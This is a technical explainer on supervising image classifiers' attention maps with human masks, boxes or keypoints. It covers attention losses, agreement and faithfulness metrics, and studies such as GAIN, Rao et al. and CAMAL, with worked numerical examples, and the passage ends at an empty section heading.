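# Training attention maps to match human-marked regions: auxiliary losses, masks and keypoints

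## How attention maps are read, trained against masks and tested

An attention map is a heatmap over an image that marks the regions a computer-vision model appears to use when it classifies the image or answers a question about it. Engineers usually compute these maps after training, for instance to check whether a boat classifier responds to the hull or to the water around it. Since 2017, researchers have also used them during training. A person or a segmentation tool marks the region that matters in each image, and an extra term in the training objective, the attention loss, penalizes the difference between the model's map and the marked region. The annotation is often a mask, which labels the image pixel by pixel, but it can also be a keypoint, a single point such as the tip of a bird's beak.

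The usual purpose of training maps to match human-marked regions is to steer a model away from spurious cues, which are features that predict the label in the training images but not in general, such as the water behind a boat. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) argue in *Right for the Right Reasons* that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behavior, then constraining them to match expert knowledge should bring the behavior closer to that knowledge too. But the explanations may not be faithful. After training, a map may cover the right region because the model now bases its decision on that region, or because training changed the map without changing the basis of the decision. How easily the map can change without the decision changing depends on how the map is calculated.

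### Four kinds of map

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and process them as a sequence. At each layer, every patch draws in information from the others in proportions given by the attention weights, which are non-negative and sum to one. Many of these models add a classification token, an extra element from which the last layer predicts the label. The simplest attention map shows how much weight this token places on each patch. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) point out in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that these raw weights show only part of the flow of information, because they leave out the earlier layers, where the patches have already exchanged content.

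Attention rollout is meant to trace the exchange of information between patches from the first layer to the last. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which the rollout after layer n is Rₙ = ½(Aₙ + I)Rₙ₋₁. Here Aₙ holds the layer's attention weights, averaged over its attention heads, and the identity matrix I represents the residual connection, which carries each patch's features forward unchanged. Neither the last-layer map nor the rollout refers to a class, so each looks the same whether it is used to explain a prediction of "cat" or "dog".

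Grad-CAM produces a different heatmap for each class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks. Each layer of these networks produces many feature maps, and each map is a grid of activations that respond to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of one class score with respect to every cell of every feature map, then averages the gradients within each map to get that map's weight. It adds up the weighted maps and applies the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero so that only features that raise the class score remain. Without ReLU, the heatmap sometimes covered more than the object in question. The heatmap has the same resolution as the layer it comes from, which was 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. For transformers, researchers treat the patch features as the grid.

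An input gradient is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each pixel. It is large where a small change to the pixel would alter the output. Ross and colleagues value it as a direct, first-order description of the decision boundary, but warn that it can shrink toward zero far from that boundary, which is where most images lie when the model is confident. Training on input gradients takes more computation than training on activations, because the optimizer has to differentiate the gradient itself, which requires an additional backward pass.

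The map that takes the least computation needs no gradient. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, combined a layer's feature maps into one by summing the absolute activations at each location, assuming that large activations indicate importance. They then trained small networks to reproduce the maps of larger ones, an early use of a loss with a map as its target, though the target came from a network, not a person. Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization*, use a similar map, the channel mean, which is computed without the class score. They average the activations over all feature maps (channels), set negative values to zero and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

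Channel averaging and Grad-CAM can produce heatmaps with different peaks from the same layer and image, and both are correct readings. Suppose a layer has two feature maps of four cells each, with activations (1.6, 0.4, 0.0, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2). Their channel mean, without rescaling, is (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), which peaks in cell 1. If the class score rises with the second feature map and does not depend on the first, Grad-CAM gives the first a weight of zero. Its heatmap is then proportional to (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2), which peaks in cell 3.

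### The attention loss and its weight

Nearly every method of this kind minimizes a sum:

total loss = task loss + λ × attention loss

The task loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The attention loss measures the difference between the attention map and the annotation, and the number λ sets its weight relative to the task loss.

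If the channel mean is (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) and an annotator has marked cells 1 and 2, the mask is (1, 1, 0, 0). The squared differences are 0.01, 0.49, 0.04 and 0.04, and their average, the squared-error loss, is 0.145. Cell 2 accounts for most of the loss because the annotator marked it but its map value is only 0.3. The gradient on that cell is seven times as large as on cell 1, so training mainly raises the map there. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 (an invented figure), the cross-entropy is 0.105. With λ at 0.5, the total loss is 0.178. With λ at 10, it is 1.555, of which 1.45 is map error, so almost all of the remaining possible reduction comes from improving the map.

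With λ close to zero, the model can use whichever cue best predicts the training labels. Ross and colleagues found that a very large λ made the cross-entropy negligible, and their classifier did no better than random guessing. They recommend raising λ until the two terms are roughly equal, which in the four-cell case means about 0.7, and report that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. Researchers more commonly choose the λ that gives the best accuracy on a validation set. This fails when the validation images contain the same spurious cue as the training images, which is when an attention loss is most needed. A model that relies on the cue then scores well, so this method selects a λ too small to prevent that reliance.

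λ need not stay constant. Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues hold it at zero for five passes over the data, while only the final classification layer trains, and then raise it over three more passes to 0.5.

The form of the attention loss depends on the type of map. Attention weights sum to one, so they cannot match a mask such as (1, 1, 0, 0), which has to be rescaled to (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). With input gradients, Ross and colleagues shrink only the values outside the relevant region, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient inside it should be. Other losses, such as the one proposed in *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026), compute separate averages inside and outside the mask.

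### Agreement and faithfulness

Agreement, also called alignment or plausibility, is the degree to which an attention map overlaps the annotated region. Faithfulness is the degree to which the map shows what the model's decision depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the standard statement of this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They argued that a test of faithfulness should not use human-provided labels, which include masks, because these record what a model ought to rely on, but a faithful explanation must be able to show a model relying on something else. They also mention systems in which a separate component learns to write explanations from human-written examples. These explanations may be convincing, but nothing in the component's training ties them to the decisions they explain.

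An attention loss can produce the same result in pictures. In the four-cell image, the optimizer could make the channel mean match the mask exactly by changing only the first feature map. The class score doesn't depend on that feature map, so no prediction would change.

The evidence on attention weights comes from text models. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that learned weights often failed to correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could yield equivalent predictions. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the experiment had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them, so the existence of alternative weights is weak evidence of what a whole trained model would do. This is a fair objection to the original experiment, but it applies less to attention losses.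 Training against a mask adjusts the parameters that compute the weights, so it amounts to a search for alternative weights that a complete model can produce.

A map can also be faithful to the model and still disagree with the annotation. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) describes a classifier that recognizes a car partly by the road beneath it. A map that correctly marks the road scores lower when compared with a box drawn around the car. A low overlap score may therefore mean either that the map is poor or that it accurately shows a model's use of background.

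### Measures of agreement

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. An attention map has graded values, so the evaluator must first turn it into a region. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only cell 1 of the four-cell map. The mask contains cells 1 and 2, so the regions share one cell out of two and the IoU is one half. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) instead keep the highest-ranked pixels, up to the number of pixels in the mask. This keeps cells 1 and 2 and raises the IoU to 1. IoU figures from papers that use different rules are therefore hard to compare.

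Pointing accuracy is the share of images in which the map's highest point falls on or near the annotated place. The four-cell map peaks in cell 1, inside the mask, so it counts as a full hit. It would still count as one if its values were (0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8), so Hundal and colleagues object that the measure ignores attention outside the mask. Bounding boxes make the problem worse because they include background along with the object. In a benchmark of 13 map methods on eight networks, Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and its relatives had the highest pointing scores against bounding boxes on most of the networks. Scoring against pixel-level masks showed that much of this lead came from saturation of the measure rather than accurate localization.

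Pixel-AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel inside the mask has a higher map value than a randomly chosen pixel outside it, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, both annotated cells (0.9 and 0.3) have higher values than the other two (both 0.2), so the score is 1. Because only the order of the values matters, a nearly flat map of (0.21, 0.21, 0.20, 0.20) would also score 1.

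The same map has an IoU of 0.5, a hit in the pointing game and a perfect pixel-AUROC, but its squared error is still substantial. A paper that reports only one measure of agreement may be reporting the one that makes its maps look best.

### Removal and insertion tests

Tests of faithfulness change the image and measure how the model's output responds. Most later work uses two tests introduced by Petsiuk and colleagues, called deletion and insertion. The deletion test blanks out pixels from the highest-ranked in the map to the lowest and records the model's confidence after each step. If the map has found what the decision depends on, confidence drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

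The table applies both tests to the four-cell image for two models. The models and their confidences are invented. Model A relies mainly on cells 1 and 2, and model B on cells 3 and 4. Both have the same map, (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). Cells 3 and 4 tie, and cell 3 goes first.

| Cells removed or restored | Removal, model A | Removal, model B | Insertion, model A | Insertion, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
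| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 1, 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Area under the curve | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

The two models have the same map and mask, so every agreement score is identical for both, but their removal and insertion scores differ.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish three kinds of brain tumor in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They added a loss that made its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. Although the loss used no tumor masks, pointing accuracy against the masks rose from 27.24% to 36.02%. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the removal score worsened from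 0.36 to 0.41, and a third test, which removes whole regions at a time, gave 0.57 with and without the loss. These changes in faithfulness are no larger than the variation between the five data splits, so the experiment gives no sign of a consistent gain and no proof of harm. For pituitary tumors, accuracy stayed above 94% even though the map's highest point fell inside the tumor in fewer than 13% of images. Earlier research had shown that information outside the tumor predicts tumor type in this dataset.

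Removal and insertion tests can give conflicting results for reasons that have little to do with training. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) compares nine methods on photographs of birds, with scores normalized by each model's confidence on the full image. One of them, a transformer called B-cos ViT, had the second-best removal score but the worst insertion score. Both tests also give better scores to maps that concentrate on a few sensitive pixels than to maps that give one value to a whole part of the bird. A change in score after training with an attention loss may therefore reflect a change in the shape of the map, or in how sharply the model's output changes when pixels are missing.

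The best-known weakness is that a photograph with a gray hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in confidence may come from the strangeness of the image rather than the loss of evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues recognized this risk from the start, noting that a classifier may misclassify an oval patch restored to a plain canvas as a balloon. They therefore inserted pixels into a blurred copy of the image, but removed pixels by replacing them with a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings.

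In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 map methods by their removal scores on over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking changed with the fill. They proved that this dependence arises even in a linear model. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output of such a model by the pixel's value times its weight, while adding random noise changes it, on average, in proportion to the weight alone. A ranking that is ideal for one fill is therefore wrong for the other. Insertion rankings were steadier, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training distribution. None of the existing fills they tested both removed the information and kept the image close to that distribution. The fill they designed improves this trade-off but does not eliminate it.

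Transformers allow a better procedure because they work on patches and can leave some out. Poolpol and colleagues compared removal methods on a breast MRI classifier. With black fill, Grad-CAM had a removal score of 0.347 and a random ordering of the patches had 0.355, which would suggest that the map was little better than a random ordering. When they suppressed the patches inside the attention calculation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random ordering 0.512. The classifier had a modest accuracy of 0.57, but the comparison used the same model and maps throughout and changed only the removal method.

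Their results also give reason for caution when comparing different kinds of map. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM over all classes to make it comparable to attention weights, its removal score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 of last-layer attention. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage had come from being given the class to explain.

### What an experiment has to establish

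Three questions separate the possible outcomes of training with an attention loss.

Agreement between the map and the human-marked regions is meaningful only on images that supplied neither labels nor masks for training, because a large network can memorize where the annotated regions lie in its training set. The evaluator's choice of map also matters, since a loss on the channel mean may not change the Grad-CAM map.

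Overlap scores cannot show whether the network's decision depends on the matched region. Testing that requires changing the image, either by removing and inserting pixels or by altering the suspected spurious cue and leaving the object alone. The comparison should include the same network trained without the attention loss, and preferably a random ordering of pixels, since a removal score means little without the score an uninformative map would get.

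An extra loss term can improve a model simply by reducing overfitting, whatever its target. Researchers can therefore tell whether a gain in accuracy came from the information in the annotation only by keeping the loss and replacing the annotated region, for example with a wrong or random one. Hundal and colleagues trained some classifiers toward true segmentation masks and others toward rough regions derived from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The maps of the CLIP-guided classifiers overlapped the masks far less, yet the two groups reached comparable accuracy.

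## Gradient penalties, Grad-CAM supervision and bounding boxes, 2017 to 2023

The earliest attention loss for images, introduced by Ross and colleagues in 2017, only penalized a network for responding to pixels that an annotator had marked as irrelevant. Later losses trained the attention map to match a target region, defined by object masks in 2018 and, by 2023, by bounding boxes, which are much quicker to draw.

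### Penalizing gradients in irrelevant regions

For each training image, the annotator supplies a grid A with a 1 at every pixel that should not matter and a 0 everywhere else. The loss for one image is

loss = −Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ + λ Σⱼ (Aⱼ · ∂/∂xⱼ Σₖ log ŷₖ)²

Here xⱼ is pixel j, ŷₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second takes the derivative of the summed log probabilities with respect to each pixel, keeps it only where A is 1, and squares it. For an image without an annotation, A is all zeros and so is the second term, so the annotator can skip most of the training set. Ross and colleagues also add a standard penalty on large parameters.

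They first tried the loss on artificial images of five by five pixels, which a network could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same color and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colors. In the other class, neither was true. Without annotations, the network learned the corner rule every time. When the annotations marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the training set, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them. At intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of the two rules.

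The better-known experiment uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A small network with two hidden layers reached 96% accuracy on the ordinary test images. Ross and colleagues then placed a gray patch of four by four pixels in a random corner of every image. In the training images, the patch's shade was 255 − 25y for digit y, so the shade alone identified the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. Trained on these images, the network scored 99.6% on the training set and 55% on the test set. Marking the patches as irrelevant and setting λ to 1,000 restored test accuracy to the level of the network trained without patches.

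This is good evidence about the network's decisions. The test images break the link between shade and digit without changing the digit, so a network that still relied on the patch would have lost accuracy. The result does not depend on how anyone interprets the map. Ross and colleagues did not run a removal test, and they call input gradients "necessarily faithful" to the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, accepts that steering a model away from a known confounder by training on an attribution method supports that method, but says such training does not replace a separate test of faithfulness.

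### What a zero gradient leaves open

An input gradient shows how the output responds to small changes in the image, but not to larger ones. The training shades of the gray patches lie 25 gray levels apart, so a staircase-shaped function, flat around 255, 230, 205 and so on and steep in between, would have a gradient of zero at every training image. It would incur no penalty but could still use the patch to predict the digit. The loss does not rule out such a function, although the small network evidently did not learn one.

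Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, proved a related result for Gaussian processes, a family of regression models with adjustable smoothness. Even if the gradient along the spurious cue is zero at every training point, the fitted function still changes as the cue moves away from those points. Making the whole function smoother reduces this change but can lower accuracy on the real task.

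They also built a harder version of the digit test. A colored decoy fills half of each image and swaps sides with the digit at random. In the test images, the decoy's color belongs to a different digit. Without any penalty, a network classified 15.1% of the test images correctly. The gradient penalty raised this to 72.5%, well short of removing the cue's influence. Heo and colleagues compared it with perturbation training, which alters the irrelevant pixels during training and requires the network to keep giving the correct label. Two versions of perturbation training each reached about 68% alone and 96.9% when combined with the gradient penalty.

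The gradients may explain why the penalty fell short. In the network trained with the penalty, the gradient on the decoy was tiny but still about a quarter as large as the gradient on the digit. The penalty had flattened the network's response to the whole image. Training can therefore reduce this loss a great deal while changing the network's reliance on the cue, relative to the object, much less.

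Annotations based on location also cannot isolate some cues. *Interpretations are useful*, a 2019 paper on a rival penalty, includes a test in which a digit's color predicts its label during training. Color and shape occupy the same pixels, so no mask can separate them. Of the penalties compared, only the paper's own removed the color bias. It works on the contributions of individual pixel colors instead of on a region of the image.

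### GAIN makes Grad-CAM trainable

A classifier's Grad-CAM map often covers only the most distinctive part of an object. That is a problem for researchers who want to use the maps as rough outlines for segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tell Me Where to Look*, designed the guided attention inference network (GAIN) to make the maps more complete. Instead of computing Grad-CAM after training, GAIN computes it within every training step:

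1. The network classifies the image and produces a score sᶜ for each class c that the image contains.
2. A backward pass from sᶜ gives the Grad-CAM weight of each feature map in the last convolutional layer. The network's parameters do not change at this point.
3. The network combines the weighted feature maps into the Grad-CAM map Aᶜ. Because this step is an ordinary convolution followed by a ReLU, a loss on Aᶜ can change the parameters that produced the feature maps.
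4. A steep sigmoid function turns Aᶜ into a soft mask T(Aᶜ), close to 1 where the map exceeds a threshold and close to 0 elsewhere. A hard threshold would have a derivative of zero almost everywhere and would block training.
5. Subtracting the masked part gives an erased image, I*ᶜ = I − T(Aᶜ) ⊙ I, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The same network then classifies the erased image.

The full loss has three terms:

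loss = classification loss + α · (1/n) Σ꜀ sᶜ(I*ᶜ) + ω · (1/n) Σ꜀ (Aᶜ − Hᶜ)²

The sums run over the n classes present in the image, and Hᶜ is the human-drawn mask for class c. Li and colleagues set α to 1 and ω to 10. The last term applies only to images with masks. It is the squared-error loss from the four-cell example, applied to Grad-CAM instead of the channel mean.

The middle term, the erasing term, penalizes a high class score after the attended region is removed from the image. Suppose the network recognizes boats partly by water and its map covers only the hull. The erased image still shows water, so the boat score stays high and the loss is large. Training can reduce the loss by extending the map over the water or by making the network less responsive to water, and the erasing term favors neither. It also does not penalize a map for covering too much, since a map that erased the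 entire image would satisfy it. Only the mask term penalizes attention on the background.

Erasing the attended region during training resembles a removal test, and it ties the map to the decision more directly than squared error does. However, it cannot also serve as an independent test of faithfulness, because the network is trained on erased images and could learn to give low scores to images with holes in them, regardless of what was erased.

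### Segmentation scores and boats out of water

To evaluate the maps, Li and colleagues kept all cells above 20% of each map's maximum and gave these regions to SEC, an existing method that trains a segmentation network from rough outlines. They used PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. The scores below are mean IoU over all classes, in percent.

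| Annotations used to train the maps | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Image labels only, original SEC | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Image labels only, with the erasing term | 55.3 | 56.8 |
| Image labels and 200 masks | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| Image labels and 1,464 masks | 60.5 | 62.1 |

The first 200 masks, covering about 2% of the training images, added 3.0 points on the validation images, and the next 1,264 added only 2.2. These gains measure agreement indirectly, because the evaluators scored regions drawn by a second network. They show that the maps became more useful as outlines of objects.

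The boat experiment is more informative about the classifier's decisions. Most boats in PASCAL VOC are on water, and the unguided classifier's maps highlighted the sea. Li and colleagues collected 50 photographs of boats without water and 50 of water without boats, then tested their already trained classifiers on them. The table gives classification accuracy in percent.

| Test images | No attention loss | Erasing term only | With 9 boat masks | With 78 boat masks |
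|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC validation | 83 | 90 | 93 | 94 |
| Boats without water | 42 | 48 | 64 | 84 |
| Water without boats | 30 | 62 | 68 | 84 |

The unguided network predicted "boat" for 70% of the photographs that showed only water. Its accuracy over both new sets was 36%, worse than the 50% it would have scored by always predicting "boat". The erasing term alone helped with empty water but hardly at all with boats on land, where it gained six points, or three photographs. Li and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to use the boat and the water together, so it no longer predicted "boat" from water alone but often missed boats on land. With 78 masks, accuracy reached 84% on both sets. Going from 9 masks to 78 added 18 points on the boat test but only one point on the ordinary validation images.

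A second experiment used a nearly symmetrical industrial camera whose two orientations differ only in small gaps and markers. The training set had 700 images, and annotators drew boxes around the distinguishing details in 40 of them. On photographs taken from new viewpoints against new backgrounds, the unguided network scored about 50%, which is chance, while GAIN classified every image correctly.

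Both experiments change the context at test time, as the random gray patches did, and support a similar conclusion, that the guided network depends less on the background. They do not isolate the cause, because every network in the boat comparison that had masks also had the erasing term, and no run replaced the masks with wrong regions. Li and colleagues also did not measure faithfulness. They judged the classifiers' maps by eye and by the segmentation scores, and treated the improved accuracy as a sign that the maps were right.

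### Four losses for bounding boxes

By the early 2020s there were several competing losses, but most of the evidence for them came from small or artificial datasets. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared four of these losses on PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two photograph collections in which an image can contain several classes. The annotations were bounding boxes. Because a box includes some background, the choice of loss matters more than it does with an exact mask.

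The L1 loss first divides the map by its highest value, so that it peaks at 1, and then averages the absolute difference between map and box. The per-pixel cross-entropy loss also asks for high values everywhere inside the box but ignores the area outside. A generalized form of the gradient penalty, called RRR*, does the reverse and only suppresses attribution outside the box. The fourth is the energy loss, which Rao and colleagues derived from an existing measure of agreement, the energy-based pointing game (EPG):

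EPG = Σⱼ Mⱼ Aⱼ⁺ / Σⱼ Aⱼ⁺  and  energy loss = −EPG

M is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and A⁺ is the map with negative values set to zero. EPG is therefore the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box. The four-cell map (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) has an EPG of 1.2 / 1.6, or 0.75, for a box around cells 1 and 2.

In this example, the object fills cells 1 and 2, but the box also includes cell 3, which is background. The table compares how three of the losses score four invented maps. Lower values are better, and −1 is the best possible energy loss.

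| Map | Where the attribution lies | L1 loss | RRR* loss | Energy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | Object only | 0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | Whole box | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | Background inside the box | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | Object and outside the box | 0.50 | 1 | −0.67 |

The L1 loss is higher for the map that matches the object exactly than for the map that fills the box. Cell 3 is background, but its target is 1, the same as for the object, so raising the map there toward 1 reduces the loss. The energy loss has no target for individual cells. If the map has a total of I inside the box and O outside, the derivative of EPG with respect to any cell inside is O / (I + O)². This is the same for object and background cells, and it shrinks to zero as the attribution outside disappears. Once all the attribution lies inside the box, the classification loss alone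 determines which cells there the map highlights.

The third row shows the drawback of that freedom: a map that lies entirely on background inside the box gets a perfect energy score. If the spurious cue is close to the object, as the water around a hull is, part of it will usually fall inside the box and go unpenalized. An exact mask would exclude that part. It would also stop the L1 loss from pulling the map onto background, though the loss would still push the map toward equal attribution over the whole object, including parts that do not help to identify it.

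Rao and colleagues trained only with boxes, then used the exact masks available for some VOC test images to measure how much of the attribution inside each box fell on the object itself. The energy loss did better than the L1 loss for every network and layer they tested. When they enlarged the training boxes by 10, 25 and 50 percent, the energy-trained maps hardly changed, while the L1-trained maps became steadily worse, as one would expect, since the L1 loss pushes attribution to fill the whole box.

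### Maps, layers and the cost in accuracy

The comparison covered four ways of computing the map. The first was Grad-CAM. The second, input-times-gradient, multiplies each pixel by its gradient. The third, integrated gradients, accumulates gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The fourth is built into B-cos networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the input pixels, with weights the network computes separately for each image. Most of the networks were versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

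Training the map at the last convolutional layer improved agreement for every type of network. At the input layer, where maps show individual pixels, the results depended on the network. With the energy loss, a B-cos network reached an EPG of 71.7% at an F1 score of 79.4% (F1 is a measure of classification quality that combines precision and recall). The best EPG for a standard ResNet-50 was 55.8%, at an F1 score of 69.0%. Rao, Böhle and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in the pixel-level maps of ordinary networks, which may make the maps hard to optimize (*Using Explanations to Guide Models*, 2023, an earlier version of the study).

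Across both datasets, the energy loss gave the best EPG scores and the L1 loss the best IoU. These rankings are weaker evidence than they seem, because each loss closely resembles the measure on which it did best. The energy loss is EPG with its sign reversed, and the L1 loss rewards maps that fill the box, as does IoU against a box. The results do show that the maps came to match boxes on new images and that few annotations suffice. With boxes for 25 VOC images, 1% of the training set, EPG rose by up to 23 points while F1 fell by 0.3 points.

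Better agreement usually came with somewhat lower classification scores, with exceptions including a network that gained 7.2 points in EPG and 1.4 in F1. Rao and colleagues point out that the VOC and COCO test images contain the same correlations as the training images, so a network that ignores context loses information that would have helped classify them. On these two datasets they measured agreement and classification quality but not faithfulness.

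The B-cos maps also need this test, even though their values add up to the network's output. The weights in that sum depend on the whole image, so a background pixel can change the weight on a bird's head without receiving any attribution itself. The decision may therefore depend on pixels that the map leaves blank.

### Birds in the wrong habitat

Rao, Böhle and colleagues tested whether networks depended on a spurious cue using Waterbirds-100, a set of composite images of birds on land or water backgrounds. In the training and validation images, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The networks were trained with bounding boxes for 1% of the training images.

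In the B-cos network with the loss applied at the input layer, the energy loss raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%, and the L1 loss raised it to 51.1%. Overall accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.2% with the energy loss and to 69.5% with the L1 loss. Rao and colleagues call waterbirds on land the worst group, but this network did worse on landbirds on water, where the energy loss raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 40.4% and the L1 loss left it unchanged.

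They also ran the experiment in reverse, asking the networks to name the habitat and using the area outside the box as the relevant region. This is a clean control because bird and habitat always match in training, so the two tasks have identical training images and labels and differ only in the region used in the attention loss. When a network correctly names the habitat in an image with a mismatched bird, it has in effect classified the image by its background. Subtracting its accuracy on these images from 100% gives the share it classified by the bird. The table uses Rao and colleagues' results for the energy loss.

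| Network and trained layer | Test images | By bird, no attention loss | By bird, loss favors bird | By bird, loss favors background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input | Waterbirds on land | 43.4% | 56.1% | 37.2% |
| B-cos, input | Landbirds on water | 37.2% | 40.4% | 29.8% |
| Standard, last layer | Waterbirds on land | 53.7% | 60.7% | 43.5% |
| Standard, last layer | Landbirds on water | 39.6% | 56.1% | 40.6% |
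| Standard, input | Waterbirds on land | 53.7% | 47.9% | 47.6% |
| Standard, input | Landbirds on water | 39.6% | 42.4% | 49.3% |

For the B-cos network, and for the standard ResNet-50 trained at its last layer, the networks guided toward the bird classified more images by the bird than the networks guided toward the background. Both versions had the same extra loss term, so the difference came from the choice of region rather than a general benefit of adding a loss. When the standard network was trained at its input layer, the two regions gave almost the same result for waterbirds on land. For landbirds on water, guidance toward the bird led to fewer images being classified by the bird than guidance toward the background. Scores varied by as much as seven points between runs, so this reversal may be noise, but there is no sign that the annotation affected this network's decisions.

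Even where guidance worked, much of the bias remained. The guided networks correctly classified more than 96% of birds in their usual habitat but only 40% to 61% of birds outside it, where guessing would give 50%.

Work in 2026 has begun to leave the map being evaluated out of the training loss. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used bounding boxes to train a gate inside a bird classifier and measured the classifier's Grad-CAM map separately. Localization improved from 0.584 to 0.715, but accuracy with a corrupted background rose only from 71.1% to 72.0%.

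## Segmentation masks as targets in six image classifiers

Segmentation masks follow the outline of an object, so they exclude the background that a bounding box includes. CAMAL (Class Activation Map Attention Learning; Hundal and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier's Grad-CAM map to cover such a mask completely. Hundal and colleagues ran removal and insertion tests, which the evaluation of GAIN did not include. They also compared real masks with rough target regions from another model.

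### Attention inside and outside the mask

Let H be the Grad-CAM map for the correct class, with values from 0 to 1, and let M be the mask, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. CAMAL takes two averages:

α = Σ H·M / Σ M  and  β = Σ H·(1 − M) / Σ (1 − M)

α is the mean attention inside the mask and β is the mean attention outside it. The attention loss is β − α, and Hundal and colleagues add it to the cross-entropy with λ set to 1. Its lowest value is −1, for a map that is 1 everywhere on the object and 0 everywhere else.

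For the four-cell map (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) with cells 1 and 2 marked, α is 0.6, β is 0.2 and the loss is −0.4. Raising either marked cell by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.05. With squared error, the gradient for cell 2 is seven times as large as for cell 1.

The loss is similar to the L1 loss that Rao and colleagues tested with bounding boxes. The average distance from the target is 1 − α inside the mask and β outside it. These add up to β − α + 1, so CAMAL in effect minimizes an L1 loss that averages object and background separately. This gives small objects more weight. If the object fills 5 cells of a 7 by 7 grid, each of those cells counts about nine times as much as a background cell. As with the L1 loss, the target is the same everywhere in the marked region, so the loss favors attention on a cat's flank as much as on its face.

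### Targets derived from CLIP

Drawing masks takes time, and several earlier methods replaced them with regions derived from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures. In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) start from a phrase such as "a photo of a bird". CLIP scores how well the phrase fits an image, and Grad-CAM applied to that score gives a coarse map of where the bird is. They then train a separate classifier with a variant of Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty. At each pixel, the penalty is the size of the classifier's input gradient multiplied by one minus the value of CLIP's map.

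They tested this on Waterbirds-100, the dataset that Rao and colleagues later used. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and habitat was 15 points higher than with the best alternative, a network with a built-in attention module. The phrase also determined which task the network learned. With phrases such as "a photo of a nature scene", and test labels that named the habitat, worst-group accuracy was 7.3 points above the 72.9% of ordinary training. The images used for these results break the link between bird and background, so the results are evidence about the network's decisions as well as its maps. Pointing accuracy was also 12.8 points higher than with the best alternative. Petryk and colleagues measured it with RISE, which hides random parts of the image, instead of the input gradients they had trained. The method failed on images where CLIP's map missed the object.

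In *PARIC*, Nautiyal, Arranz Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) tried to make the targets more reliable by drawing 50 samples from a probabilistic version of CLIP and combining the resulting maps. On the same bird images, overall accuracy was 96.80% with the median map and 96.65% with the original method, a difference well within the variation between runs. They judged the maps only by eye.

Hundal and colleagues object that CLIP learned to recognize images rather than outline objects. When they inspected its maps for photographs of pets and flowers, some covered only fragments of the object and others lay on the background. They give examples but don't report how often this happened.

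### Why suppression alone cannot restore missing attention

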